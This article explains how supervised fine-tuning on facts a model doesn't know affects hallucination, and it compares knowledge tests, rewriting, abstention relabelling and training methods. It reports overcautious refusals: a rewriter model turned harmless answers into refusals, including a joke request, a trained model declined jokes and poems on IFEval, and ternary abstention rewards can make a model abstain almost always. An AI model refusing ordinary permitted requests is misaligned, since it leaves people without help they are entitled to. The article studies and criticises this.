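Question-and-answer testing works worst for code. In one example, the request was to generate Tribonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous three. The answer had 16 knowledge-dependent claims, including how Python uses the keyword "def". Qwen passed on all but the claim that a Tribonacci index is a non-negative integer, which it failed because some of its answers started the sequence at 1 or extended it to negative numbers. Both conventions are legitimate, and neither affects the program. A more direct test would be to have the student write the program, perhaps after a few examples, and run it.

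### What each test costs

The table compares the model calls each method needs, excluding quality scoring and rewriting answers. The row for claim-conditioned probability assumes a 200-token answer and ten alternatives per token, since Wu and colleagues don't say how many alternatives they used. The Recall Rewrite row uses the OASST1 average of 11.5 knowledge-dependent claims.

| Method | Student, per example | Other models, per example | Student, per 100,000 examples | Other models, per 100,000 examples |
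|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOVA | 10 full answers | 110 entailment checks | 1 million full answers | 11 million entailment checks |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 1 pass over the target | 1 call to split claims, 2,000 entailment checks | 100,000 passes | 100,000 calls, 200 million entailment checks |
| Recall Rewrite | 115 short answers | about 128 calls to GPT-5-mini | 11.5 million short answers | about 12.8 million calls |

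These calls differ greatly in how much compute they need. NOVA's entailment model has only 0.3 billion parameters, so its checks take little compute, and most of the compute goes to generating the ten answers. The 110 checks compare the answers with each other (45 pairs) and with the target (10 pairs), with each pair checked in both directions. Recall Rewrite needs far more calls to a capable model, but it uses 115 student answers per example, while applying SliCK's full 170 runs to every claim would take about 1,955.

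Becker and colleagues paid $43.98 in API fees for 3,468 examples, using discounted batch calls. Rewriting the training answers cost $3.44, and the rest went on the test: $27.64 for writing the questions, $10.92 for judging the answers and $1.98 for splitting the claims. The test cost about 1.2 cents per example, excluding the cost of running the student. At the same prices, testing 100,000 examples of the same length would cost roughly $1,170. Neither Si and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues publish comparable figures.

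Even so, Becker and colleagues see their method as more useful for precise diagnosis than as a complete procedure for large datasets. A developer with millions of examples could first test a random sample to find out which kinds of question the student tends to fail.

A developer testing a second base model can reuse Recall Rewrite's claims and questions, and pays only to collect and judge the new answers. Judging would cost about $315 per 100,000 examples at the prices above. With NOVA, the developer has to generate all the answers again. Claim-conditioned probability needs another pass over the targets, and new entailment checks wherever the second model's likely alternatives differ from the first's.

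Two models can have similar totals but fail on different claims, so each model needs its own test. OLMo 3 7B passed the test on 80.7 per cent of the knowledge-dependent claims in OASST1, almost the same share as Qwen, but its 7,685 unknown claims could all be among Qwen's 8,199, or the two sets could have none in common.

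## Dropping, rewriting or relabelling what the student does not know

Suppose a student knows that Agnes Thorvald was a Norwegian botanist who catalogued the mosses of Svalbard, but a knowledge test shows that it doesn't know her dates, her birthplace or the year of the catalogue. If a training answer includes those details, the developer has to decide what the student should copy instead. The table shows what the main treatments would do to that answer.

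| Treatment | Resulting target answer |
|---|---|
| Drop the example | None |
| Replace the answer with an abstention | "I don't know." |
| Use the student's own answer | "Agnes Thorvald (1871–1950) was a Norwegian botanist. Born in Bergen, she catalogued the mosses of Svalbard." |
| Use the student's own answer after a fact-check | "Agnes Thorvald was a Norwegian botanist who catalogued the mosses of Svalbard." |
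| Remove the unknown claims and rewrite | "Agnes Thorvald was a Norwegian botanist who published a catalogue of the mosses of Svalbard." |
| Keep the answer and flag the doubtful claims | The original answer, then a note that her dates, her birthplace and the year of the catalogue are uncertain |

Dropping the example is the simplest choice and adds no new errors to the data. It works well for short answers that each contain one fact. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, it prevented most of the damage from long training and did no harm in short runs. Dropping a longer answer also removes the known claims in it and an example of a good reply. Gekhman and colleagues point out another drawback, which is that unknown examples can be useful for teaching a model to express uncertainty.

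### Replacing the answer with "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues tested relabelling on their training set of half Known and half Unknown facts by changing every Unknown answer to "I don't know". With early stopping, the resulting model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right, compared with 43.0 per cent for the model trained on the true answers, which answered every question. The model trained on the relabelled data therefore got about 36 per cent of all the test questions right.

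| Targets for unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| True answers | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The relabelled model therefore gave fewer right answers. With early stopping, its share of right answers fell by 6.7 percentage points and its share of wrong answers fell by 34.6. Under the scoring rule that deducts c points for an error, this improves the score if c is above about 0.19.

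Accuracy on answered questions rises only if the model abstains mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Abstaining at random would have left accuracy at 43.0 per cent, while abstaining only on questions it would have got wrong would have raised it to 43.0/58.7, or 73.3 per cent. The actual figure of 61.8 per cent is a little over halfway between the two.

Developers of commercial models have used similar methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a procedure that creates new questions instead of relabelling old ones:

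1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have it judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have it write a refusal as the target.

The last step targets confident errors, since a vague answer would not count as informative. Because the passages come from the pretraining data, the model has already been trained on every fact it is asked about. Some refusals will therefore be about facts it has stored but fails to recall. The account of the procedure includes no measurement of its effect.

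The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes fine-tuning a small Microsoft model on trivia questions. The target was the correct answer if the base model usually got the question right, and a refusal if it usually got it wrong. The developers also had GPT-4o write an unanswerable variant of each question, always with a refusal as the target. They then used DPO to teach the model to prefer a correct answer to a refusal, and a refusal to a wrong answer. Phi-4 scores poorly on SimpleQA because, according to the report, training a model to refuse also removes its lucky guesses. A model that gets 6 per cent of such questions right might end up with 3 per cent right, 3 per cent wrong and 94 per cent refused.

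*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a language model built mainly for Tamil. Its developers planned to screen their training answers for unknown facts but never generated that part of the data. They decided not to teach new facts through fine-tuning at all, and to have the model get them from supplied passages and tool calls instead. For example, the model learns to call a lookup tool when asked who currently holds an office. This is more useful than abstaining, provided the tool is available when a user asks.

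### Where abstention training falls short

Relabelling needs a reliable test of what the student knows. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes a common method in which the student answers each question, and the developer keeps the original target if the answer is right and replaces it with "I don't know" if it is wrong. With one answer per question, a fact that the student recalls 70 per cent of the time has a 30 per cent chance of being labelled unknown. Two facts that the student knows equally well can then get opposite labels, which makes its own knowledge a less reliable guide to when it should abstain.

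R-Tuning, a 2024 method, samples several answers to each question and relabels the questions the model is uncertain about. *KARL* (2026) argues that this kind of SFT teaches fixed patterns of refusal and needs new labels for each model. It proposes reinforcement learning instead.

Some errors are also harder to train away than others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors that draw on a model's real knowledge of a subject from errors with no such connection. A model makes a connected error if it places a painter's birth in the city where she worked, and an unconnected one if it invents a birthplace for a botanist it doesn't know. After training on refusals for 1,000 unconnected errors, with 1,000 correct answers left unchanged, a LLaMA model refused 82 per cent of new questions of that kind, but only 28 per cent of questions that led to connected errors.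 Even after training on connected errors, it refused only 33 per cent of new ones. Abstention training may therefore work well for questions about people like Thorvald but poorly for wrong details about someone famous.

### Using the student's own answers

Lin and colleagues' method, FLAME, tries to keep unknown facts out by having the student write the answers. The developer first classifies each prompt by whether it needs a factual answer. For example, "Please give me a brief history of coffee" needs one, but a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. Prompts that don't need facts keep their human answers. For each of the others, the base model sees the five most similar prompts with their human answers, then writes ten answers, which become the targets.

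Llama 2 70B scored 49.5 on FActScore for biographies when trained with FLAME, up from 44.7 when trained only on human answers. False claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, and true ones from 21.1 to 19.9. A judge preferred the FLAME model's answers to those of the model trained only on human answers 51.2 per cent of the time. Sorting the prompts evidently helped, because a model trained on a mixture of human and self-written answers to every prompt won only 47.6 per cent of the time and scored 48.4 on biographies. The base model, prompted with five examples, had scored 53.1, so FLAME reduced the loss of accuracy from fine-tuning but did not remove it.

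The method's weakness is that a model can write things it doesn't know. Asked about Thorvald, the uninformed student would invent a birthplace, and FLAME would then train it on the invention. Becker and colleagues found no benefit from FLAME when they applied it to Qwen 3 4B, a much smaller model. After FLAME, 34.0 per cent of claims in biographies were supported, compared with 36.0 per cent after ordinary SFT. A small model's own answers probably contain more false claims, which could explain the different results, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

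A study of reinforcement learning gives another reason to be careful about training a model on text it wrote itself. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on questions with a reward that depended only on the final answer. They collected false statements from the reasoning that led to correct answers, then used multiple-choice questions to test whether the models selected those statements more often after training. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for false statements about questions left out of training. The models also became less likely to abstain on the rewarded statements. The results were almost the same when the reasoning had later retracted the statement. This isn't a test of SFT, but FLAME also increases the probability of everything in the student's answer, including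 its errors.

Becker and colleagues address this with a method they call Evidence Rewrite. The base model answers each factual prompt, then writes a version about twice as long. GPT-4o-mini splits the longer version into claims, checks each against passages from Wikipedia and writes a new answer from only the supported claims, or a refusal if too few remain. The longer version matters because the check removes so much. Without the longer version, the share of supported claims in the trained model's biographies fell from 42.3 to 37.8 per cent.

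Fact-checking removes false guesses but keeps correct ones. If the uninformed student correctly guesses "Born in Tromsø", the claim passes the check and trains the student to guess, although this happens far less often than under FLAME. Fact-checking also removes true claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

### Removing the unknown claims

The remaining approach cuts the claims the student doesn't know from the human answer. Wu and colleagues use claim-conditioned probability to find and remove the most uncertain quarter of the claims. Becker and colleagues' preferred method, Recall Rewrite, removes the claims that fail its question-and-answer test and then uses GPT-5-mini to repair the text.

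Rewriting usually changes little of the answer. The median rewritten answer kept 97 per cent of the original's characters. In one training example, an answer about how much wood a woodchuck would chuck relied on a fact the student did not know, that woodchucks eat up to a pound of vegetation a day. Throughout, the rewritten answer says "a modest amount" instead.

But the rewriter also makes mistakes. In one answer, it removed a song's title and singer but left in a question about whether the user wanted to know more about "the song". In another, removing one claim about a feature of the Rust programming language led it to rewrite a working program.

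Its worst fault was refusing unnecessarily. It turned 302 of the 3,467 answers into refusals, including 7 from which the test had removed nothing. One of these 7 was the answer to a simple logic puzzle about whether someone who has eaten no food today can have eaten pizza. In 114 of the refusals, at most a quarter of the knowledge-dependent claims had failed the test. More than half of those 114 answers contained code, including the program for Tribonacci numbers. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding a refusal when no claim has been removed.

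### Comparing the treatments on one model

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on each version of the OASST1 data with the same settings. The table gives their results for 500 biographies, and its last column gives the supported share on WildHalu. The numbers of false claims are approximate because they are calculated from the supported claims and the supported share.

| Training answers | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Supported share | FActScore | WildHalu: supported share |
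|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (standard SFT) | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 | 73.0% |
| Uncertain claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite's FActScore is more than twice that of standard SFT. However, each refusal counts as 100, and the Recall Rewrite model refused 252 of the 500 requests. Those refusals contribute 25,200 of its 38,200 points. The 248 biographies it wrote contribute the other 13,000, an average of about 52 each. The same calculation for standard SFT gives about 34.

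These two averages cover different people, but Becker and colleagues also compared the 248 people that both models wrote about. Biographies from the standard SFT model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, while those from the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The supported share rose from about 48.5 to 56.3 per cent, a gain of about 8 points, compared with 20 in the table and 42 in FActScore.

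If the standard model had refused to answer about the same 252 people, with its other answers unchanged, that refusal policy alone would have given it a FActScore between 70 and 75, almost as high as Recall Rewrite's.

The refusals still prevented many errors. Standard SFT wrote biographies of 248 of the 252 people. In 224 of them, fewer than 40 per cent of the claims were true, and only one, of the Brazilian president Lula da Silva, was at least 70 per cent true. Another described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show. By declining these requests, Recall Rewrite avoided about 5,100 false claims and lost about 1,400 true ones. In the biographies it did write, it made about 1,900 fewer false claims and 1,100 fewer true ones than standard SFT. Declining therefore avoided nearly four false claims for each true one lost, compared with fewer than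 two in the biographies it wrote.

The refusals were less accurate on WildHalu, whose subjects are less obscure. Eight of the 55 refusals were about subjects on which the standard SFT model got at least 70 per cent of its claims right. One was the blood thinner Lovenox, about which that model made 21 claims, all correct.

Removing uncertain claims may be the better choice for a developer who wants the model to keep answering. It left the number of true claims in biographies almost unchanged and eliminated about 2,900 false ones, with hardly any refusals. Another experiment suggests that this method, which takes fewer resources, is closer to Recall Rewrite than it appears in the table. When Becker and colleagues kept Recall Rewrite's edited answers but cut the refusals in its training data from 302 to 100, the model declined only 66 biographies. Its supported share fell to 43.9 per cent, slightly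 below the 45.1 per cent for removing uncertain claims.

The refusal examples evidently account for much of Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies, but the same 302 refusals had little effect when the other answers contained many unknown claims. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may be chance. In a repetition on OLMo 3 7B, Recall Rewrite again had a higher supported share than standard SFT (47.3 per cent against 37.3) and produced more refusals (120 against 3).

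### Better or only more reluctant

A model that refuses more often will catch more of the questions it should refuse, even if it has learned nothing about its own knowledge, so a fair test must also include questions it should answer. UnknownBench has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. Together they determine how many answerable questions it refuses. Each cell gives the percentage for standard SFT, then for Recall Rewrite.

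| Unanswerable questions | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 83.1 → 74.0 | 56.6 → 64.1 | 12 → 23 | 72.6 → 70.8 |
| Invented concepts | 79.0 → 71.4 | 43.9 → 66.3 | 12 → 27 | 66.1 → 69.9 |
| Real questions with an invented noun | 67.7 → 62.6 | 50.7 → 79.1 | 24 → 47 | 63.3 → 65.9 |

Becker and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, on which Recall Rewrite leads in all three sets with 68.7 to 69.9. But a model that refused every question would score 66.7, with a precision of 50 and a recall of 100. Accuracy is more informative here, because that model would get only 50 per cent. Recall Rewrite gains 3 to 4 points of accuracy on two sets and loses 2 on the other. It learned to refuse more selectively in some cases, but the improvement is modest.

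The benchmark may also underrate it. A question counts as "answerable" if an answer exists, even if this student doesn't know it, so some of the refusals that lower its precision may be correct.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) checks whether a model is refusing questions it could answer, using a second prompt that forces it to answer the ones it has just refused. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions, get 45 right and refuse the other 40. When forced to answer those 40, one model gets 4 right and the other gets 20. The second model had refused many questions it could answer, though the two models' original scores were identical.

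Refusals can also spread to requests that need no facts. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as putting a title in angle brackets. The Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems, riddles and raps. It met the instructions on 13.3 per cent of those 30, compared with 66.7 per cent for standard SFT. On prompts where its reply contained no refusal, the two models were almost equal (56.3 against 56.5 per cent). The rewriter probably caused the problem by adding faulty refusals to the training data, including one to the prompt "Tell me a funny joke!" A developer could catch most of these by reading a few hundred refusals before training.

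### Keeping the answer and flagging the doubts

Wu and colleagues designed UNIT to avoid losing detail. It keeps the human answer unchanged and adds a "reflection" section that lists the claims the student is uncertain about. The fine-tuned model should then answer a new question in full and end with a list of the claims it is uncertain about.

To test whether the list warns readers about errors, they calculate honesty balanced accuracy:

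½ × (share of false claims listed + share of true claims not listed)

UNIT scored between 50.5 and 54.7 per cent, compared with an average of 50 per cent for a list chosen at random. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 44 of them false, and lists 25. At the best score of 54.7, the list would contain about 13 false claims and 12 true ones. The other 75 claims would include about 31 false ones, so a reader who trusted only those 75 would be wrong 41 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a reader who trusted all 100.

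When Wu and colleagues scored the lists against claim-conditioned probability instead of the truth, balanced accuracy reached about 70 per cent in many settings. The students had therefore partly learned to predict which claims this measure would mark as uncertain, but the measure is a weak guide to errors.

A better measure of uncertainty would improve the lists, but UNIT would still train the uninformed student to write "Born in Tromsø" before expressing any doubt, with the same loss on those words as in ordinary SFT. Across all settings, Wu and colleagues found no significant change in the truthfulness or helpfulness of the answers themselves. UNIT can warn readers, but they still have to check the facts.

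### Combining knowledge and quality in one score

An answer the student can support isn't necessarily worth copying. When Si and colleagues selected answers by familiarity alone, the resulting model followed instructions badly. A developer can combine measures of knowledge and quality in several ways. In the invented examples below, k is a knowledge score and q is a quality score, both from 0 to 1, and the student is the uninformed one.

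| Example | k | q | Average of ranks | Hard filter (both at least 0.5) | Product k × q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-word antonym | 1.00 | 0.30 | (1 + 3)/2 = 2 | dropped | 0.30 |
| An explanation of the Moon's phases | 0.80 | 0.80 | (2 + 2)/2 = 2 | kept | 0.64 |
| The answer about Agnes Thorvald | 0.05 | 0.95 | (3 + 1)/2 = 2 | dropped | 0.05 |

NOVA averages each example's quality and knowledge ranks, so the two scores don't have to be on the same scale. But a high quality rank can offset a low knowledge rank, and all three examples here tie.

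Averaging each answer's ranks for quality and familiarity is reasonable if the developer keeps only a small share of the answers, but risky if they keep a large share. If the two rankings are independent and the developer keeps the best 5 per cent, an answer with the top rank for quality gets in only if it is among the most familiar 32 per cent (√0.10). If they keep 15 per cent, it needs to be among the most familiar 55 per cent (√0.30), and if they keep half, it gets in even if it is the least familiar of all. These limits are looser still if the best-rated answers tend to be less familiar.

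A hard filter removes the Thorvald answer however well it is written. But near the cut-off, it keeps some answers and drops others that the test can't reliably distinguish from them.

Using the product as the example's weight in the training loss avoids this. The Thorvald answer then has about 5 per cent of the total weight of these three examples, instead of a third. It still gives the student some practice in guessing, and twenty such answers together weigh as much as one with full weight. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) also uses a graded score to guide training, but the score covers only knowledge. It estimates how well the student knows each example by sampling several answers.

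All these rules treat an answer as a whole. For long answers, it makes more sense to remove the unknown claims first and then score the quality of the rewritten text. Scoring after the rewrite would also catch answers that the rewriter has damaged.

The product also gives the most weight to the facts the student knows best, which is a flaw because PaLM 2-S learned most from facts it recalled only some of the time. One solution is to replace k with 2k, capped at 1, so that any fact the student gets right at least half the time has full weight.

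For long answers, the evidence is mixed on whether a stricter test for known claims helps. Becker and colleagues replaced their default test with the strictest version, keeping the number of refusals fixed at 100. The share of claims that were supported rose from 43.9 to 49.8 per cent on biographies but fell from 82.8 to 82.3 per cent on WildHalu, where the model also made 800 fewer true claims.

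## Training on unknown facts with less damage

Dropping, rewriting and relabelling all require testing what the student knows, which may be impractical for a developer with millions of examples. They also prevent the student from learning the new facts, which some developers want it to learn, such as a company fine-tuning a model on its product catalogue. Other methods leave the target answers unchanged and alter how the student trains on them, or what training comes before and after SFT.

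### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training sooner. In Gekhman and colleagues' short-answer tests, unknown examples did no harm if training ended when accuracy on a development set peaked, because the model had learned few of them by then. Early stopping therefore doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts.

The best stopping point differs between training runs. Accuracy peaked after roughly 240 to 480 updates in that study, but after about 1,000 to 2,000 in Kaplan and colleagues' replication. Gekhman and colleagues also warn that early stopping may work less well on a mixture of many tasks, each with its own best stopping point. For example, if trivia peaks after two epochs and coding after six, no single stopping point is best for both.

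Developers can also lose known facts by choosing when to stop training based on which answers judges prefer. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Alpaca, they chose epoch 4 as the stopping point because judges preferred its answers most often there. Accuracy on known facts had peaked at 86.9 per cent at epoch 3 and fell to 80.3 per cent at epoch 4, a loss of 15 of the 229 test questions.

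Even a short training run may do damage when the answers are long. Wu and colleagues trained for only three epochs, and adding more answers full of specialist facts still made the student's writing less truthful. A student may learn to fill its answers with names, dates and citations well before it has memorised any particular one. Gekhman and colleagues' test could not have detected this change, because their model already gave a short factual answer to every question.

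### Training only the attention layers

Because the feed-forward layers seem to store many of a model's facts, Kaplan and colleagues froze them in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and trained only the attention layers on their mixture of known and unknown facts. The model learned 1 per cent of the new facts. Its final accuracy on held-out known facts was 93.1 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent after standard SFT. It answered 94.6 per cent of the known training questions correctly, so it had learned the task.

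The benefit seems to come from not learning the new facts rather than from training attention weights in particular. When the researchers trained only some of the feed-forward weights, the student learned 24 per cent of the new facts and scored 88.3 per cent on held-out facts. When they trained a different part of those weights, it learned 9 per cent and scored 91.8 per cent. Learning fewer new facts didn't always go with higher accuracy, since training a single attention matrix sometimes taught the student almost none of them but left accuracy at only 90.1 per cent.

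The method may need adjusting for larger models. Kaplan and colleagues report that training all the attention weights did not prevent the forgetting in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They had to restrict training to one matrix in each attention layer.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation is for developers who do want the new facts learned. It adds a penalty when the student's predictions move away from those of a teacher, which is a frozen copy of the student from earlier in training:

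L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_distill = average over tokens of τ² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The method divides both models' scores by a temperature τ before comparing their distributions. A τ below 1 gives the most likely tokens more weight.

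The procedure in the controlled experiment has three steps:

1. Train the student for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format.
2. Freeze a copy of it as the teacher.
3. Continue training the student on known and unknown facts with the combined loss, using λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

The results depend on when the teacher is copied from the model. A copy frozen before any fine-tuning slowed the learning of new facts and gave the lowest accuracy on old ones, perhaps because it made the format harder for the student to learn. Copies from later epochs had already begun to forget old facts.

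A student can learn a fact while staying close to a teacher that doesn't know it. Suppose the teacher gives each of 20 towns a probability of 0.05 as Agnes Thorvald's birthplace. Ordinary SFT on the answer Tromsø pushes that town's probability towards 1. With λ and τ both at 1, the combined loss is lowest when the student gives Tromsø a probability of 0.525, halfway between the teacher's 0.05 and 1. With τ at 0.5, the loss is lowest at about 0.54. In both cases, Tromsø becomes the student's most likely answer by a wide margin, but training stops raising its probability at that point, and the other towns keep nearly half of the total.

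With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out known facts fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 points under standard SFT, and the student learned almost as many new facts. Kaplan and colleagues also tried several established ways of limiting changes to the weights, but none worked nearly as well. The table gives the final results for the same model and data.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
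|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay (shrinks all weights) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty for moving weights away from an earlier copy | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (protects weights that matter for known facts) | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA (trains small added matrices) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
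| Standard SFT without the unknown facts | n/a | 95.8% |

If interference causes the forgetting, a penalty on predictions should work better than one on weights, because it acts directly on the competition between answers. A further test with invented places supports this. Applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position kept the loss to about 3 points, while using 76 random tokens instead left it at about 10, the same as standard SFT.

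Self-distillation also worked on the two larger models, where accuracy on known facts ended at about 95 per cent instead of 85 or 86.

### The test on ordinary instructions

The first step of the controlled procedure uses facts already sorted by a knowledge test, so the procedure doesn't help a developer who can't run one. On Alpaca, however, Kaplan and colleagues trained on the raw examples and used the knowledge test only to build the evaluation. They kept the settings for self-distillation unchanged.

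| Training on Alpaca | AlpacaEval at epoch 4 | Known facts at epoch 5 | Points below the peak of 86.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 38.8% | 82.1% | n/a |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 |

By the end of training, self-distillation and attention-only training had both preserved more known facts than standard SFT. The AlpacaEval differences are less certain, because the test used 200 instructions and the same base model scored between 37.8 and 39.8 per cent on repeated runs. Self-distillation's lead over standard SFT is no larger than that variation. Attention-only training may reduce quality somewhat, although its best score, at epoch 2, was 50.3 per cent.

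The peak in the last column is the standard SFT run's score at epoch 3. If that run had stopped there, it would have kept as many known facts as either alternative. The self-distillation run scored highest at the end, so its 1.7-point difference is not a decline during training. On this dataset, the practical advantage of both alternatives is that the developer doesn't have to find the right epoch to stop at.

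None of these tests measures whether the student still guesses when asked about facts it never knew, though there is some reason to expect that it does. In the controlled experiment, the attention-only student got 99 per cent of the unknown training questions wrong. None of the target answers in that data was an abstention, so the student presumably named a place or a language each time. The teacher in self-distillation had also been trained for an epoch to answer every question, and the penalty keeps the student close to that behaviour. A developer who adopts either method should still test the student with questions about obscure and invented people.

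### Limiting confidence in doubtful facts

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, change the loss only on words that state facts. Their method gives each sentence of a target answer a risk score from 0 to 1, according to how weakly supported its facts are. A sentence that depends on a riskier one inherits the higher score. On the factual words of a risky sentence, the loss gains an extra term proportional to

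−log(1 − p)

where p is the student's probability for the target word. This term grows as the student becomes more confident, so it works against the ordinary loss. It applies only when the target word is already the student's first choice and would remain so after the intended reduction.

PRISM therefore limits how confident the student becomes in a doubtful fact but doesn't stop it from learning the fact. For the uninformed student, the extra term would have no effect on "Tromsø" until ordinary training had made it the student's first choice. The risk score also describes the text rather than what the student knows. If the answer about Thorvald is true and well supported, it should have a low score, and PRISM would barely change the training on it.

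Compared with standard SFT, PRISM raised the average of three factual tests by 0.5 points on Qwen3 4B, 2.8 on Qwen3 8B and 1.4 on Llama 3.1 8B, with no loss in the average of four general tests. But all three factual tests supply the model with reference text, so they measure how well it uses that text, not whether it invents facts from memory. The result also depends on the strength of the extra term. Two of the four settings tried on Qwen3 4B gave a lower factual average than standard SFT.

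### Learning in stages

Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, start from the finding that the best training data are MaybeKnown facts, which a model recalls only some of the time. They fine-tune on these facts, test the model again on the whole training set, and then fine-tune on the facts that are now MaybeKnown. In the second stage they add a fifth of the facts that have become HighlyKnown, to reduce forgetting.

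A second stage of training raised accuracy on test questions slightly, from 32.98 per cent to 33.80 for Qwen2 7B and from 39.16 to 39.59 for Llama 3 8B. Further rounds did not improve Qwen2's accuracy.

Gradual learning helps little with facts the model does not know. After the first stage, only 3.4 per cent of Qwen2's Unknown facts had moved into either of the top two categories, compared with 31 per cent of the WeaklyKnown ones. Some of that movement was noise, since about 5,300 facts moved up from the bottom two categories when Li and colleagues tested the untrained model twice, compared with about 10,400 after the first stage. The method suits a developer who wants to get more out of partly known facts, but it requires at least two full knowledge tests.

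### Teaching the facts first

Another option is to teach the model the unknown facts before SFT begins. If the uninformed student first learns about Thorvald from ordinary documents, training on "Born in Tromsø" gives it practice in recalling a fact instead of guessing. Becker and colleagues consider continued pretraining better suited than SFT to adding knowledge, because a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a fact reliably and SFT datasets are comparatively small.

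*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) tests this idea with a method called Prereq-Tune, which teaches the model the facts behind the SFT answers in a separate stage before SFT. For long answers, a model trained this way on entirely fictitious data was more factual than every comparison model trained on real data. SFT on the same fictitious data without the earlier stage gave the worst result of all. This is strong evidence that the harm depends on whether the model already knows the facts when SFT begins. GPT-4 wrote the fictitious data, but a model trained directly on GPT-4's output did much worse, so copying a stronger model doesn't explain the gain.

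Teaching the facts first can still cause forgetting during that earlier stage, as it did in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment with biographies of invented people. Mixing old biographies into the new data only partly prevented this. A developer would therefore need to test after this stage whether the student still knows the old facts and has learned the new ones.

### What later training stages change

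Most commercial models go through further training after SFT, and Goldberg thought teaching a model to abstain required reinforcement learning. Becker and colleagues tested public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, after each of three successive stages: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the same base model after SFT alone on Recall Rewrite data. The numbers of false claims are calculated from the other figures.

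| OLMo 3 7B | Biographies refused (of 500) | True claims | False claims | Biographies: supported share | WildHalu: supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| After DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| Recall Rewrite, SFT only | 120 | 3,730 | 4,200 | 47.3% | 82.7% |

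The later stages removed more than half of the false claims in biographies without reducing the number of true ones. Much of this reduction probably came from refusing to write about obscure people, since the share of supported claims hardly changed on WildHalu, where even the final model refused only 29 of 500 requests. Reinforcement learning seems to have reduced false claims in other ways too, because it cut about 1,700 of them from biographies while the model refused only 29 more requests than before.

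Most of the new refusals appeared after DPO, before reinforcement learning began, and Recall Rewrite produced refusals with SFT alone. Reinforcement learning is therefore not necessary to teach the student to abstain, provided that someone has found out what the student knows and placed the refusals accordingly.

### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can also directly train the student to abstain. In a common method, GRPO, the student answers each question several times. Training then makes answers that score above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

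*TruthRL* (2025) compares two rewards. A binary reward gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer. If at least one answer in the group sampled for a question is correct, abstentions and wrong answers both become less likely. If no answer is correct, their likelihood doesn't change. This reward therefore never makes abstentions more likely, and in the experiment they fell to nearly zero. A ternary reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group with only abstentions and wrong answers, abstentions score above average and become more likely. This reward kept abstentions at a meaningful level, and they became rarer in groups where at least one answer was correct.

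*KARL* describes how the ternary reward can make the model abstain almost all the time. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group's average by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose the model answers a question wrongly three times and abstains once. The scores are −1, −1, −1 and 0, which puts the abstention 1.73 standard deviations above the average. It would still be 1.73 above if abstaining scored −0.9. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the size of the reward for abstaining therefore makes no difference, as long as it is higher than the score for a wrong answer. A model that gets many questions wrong early in training can learn to abstain before it has learned to recall what it knows.

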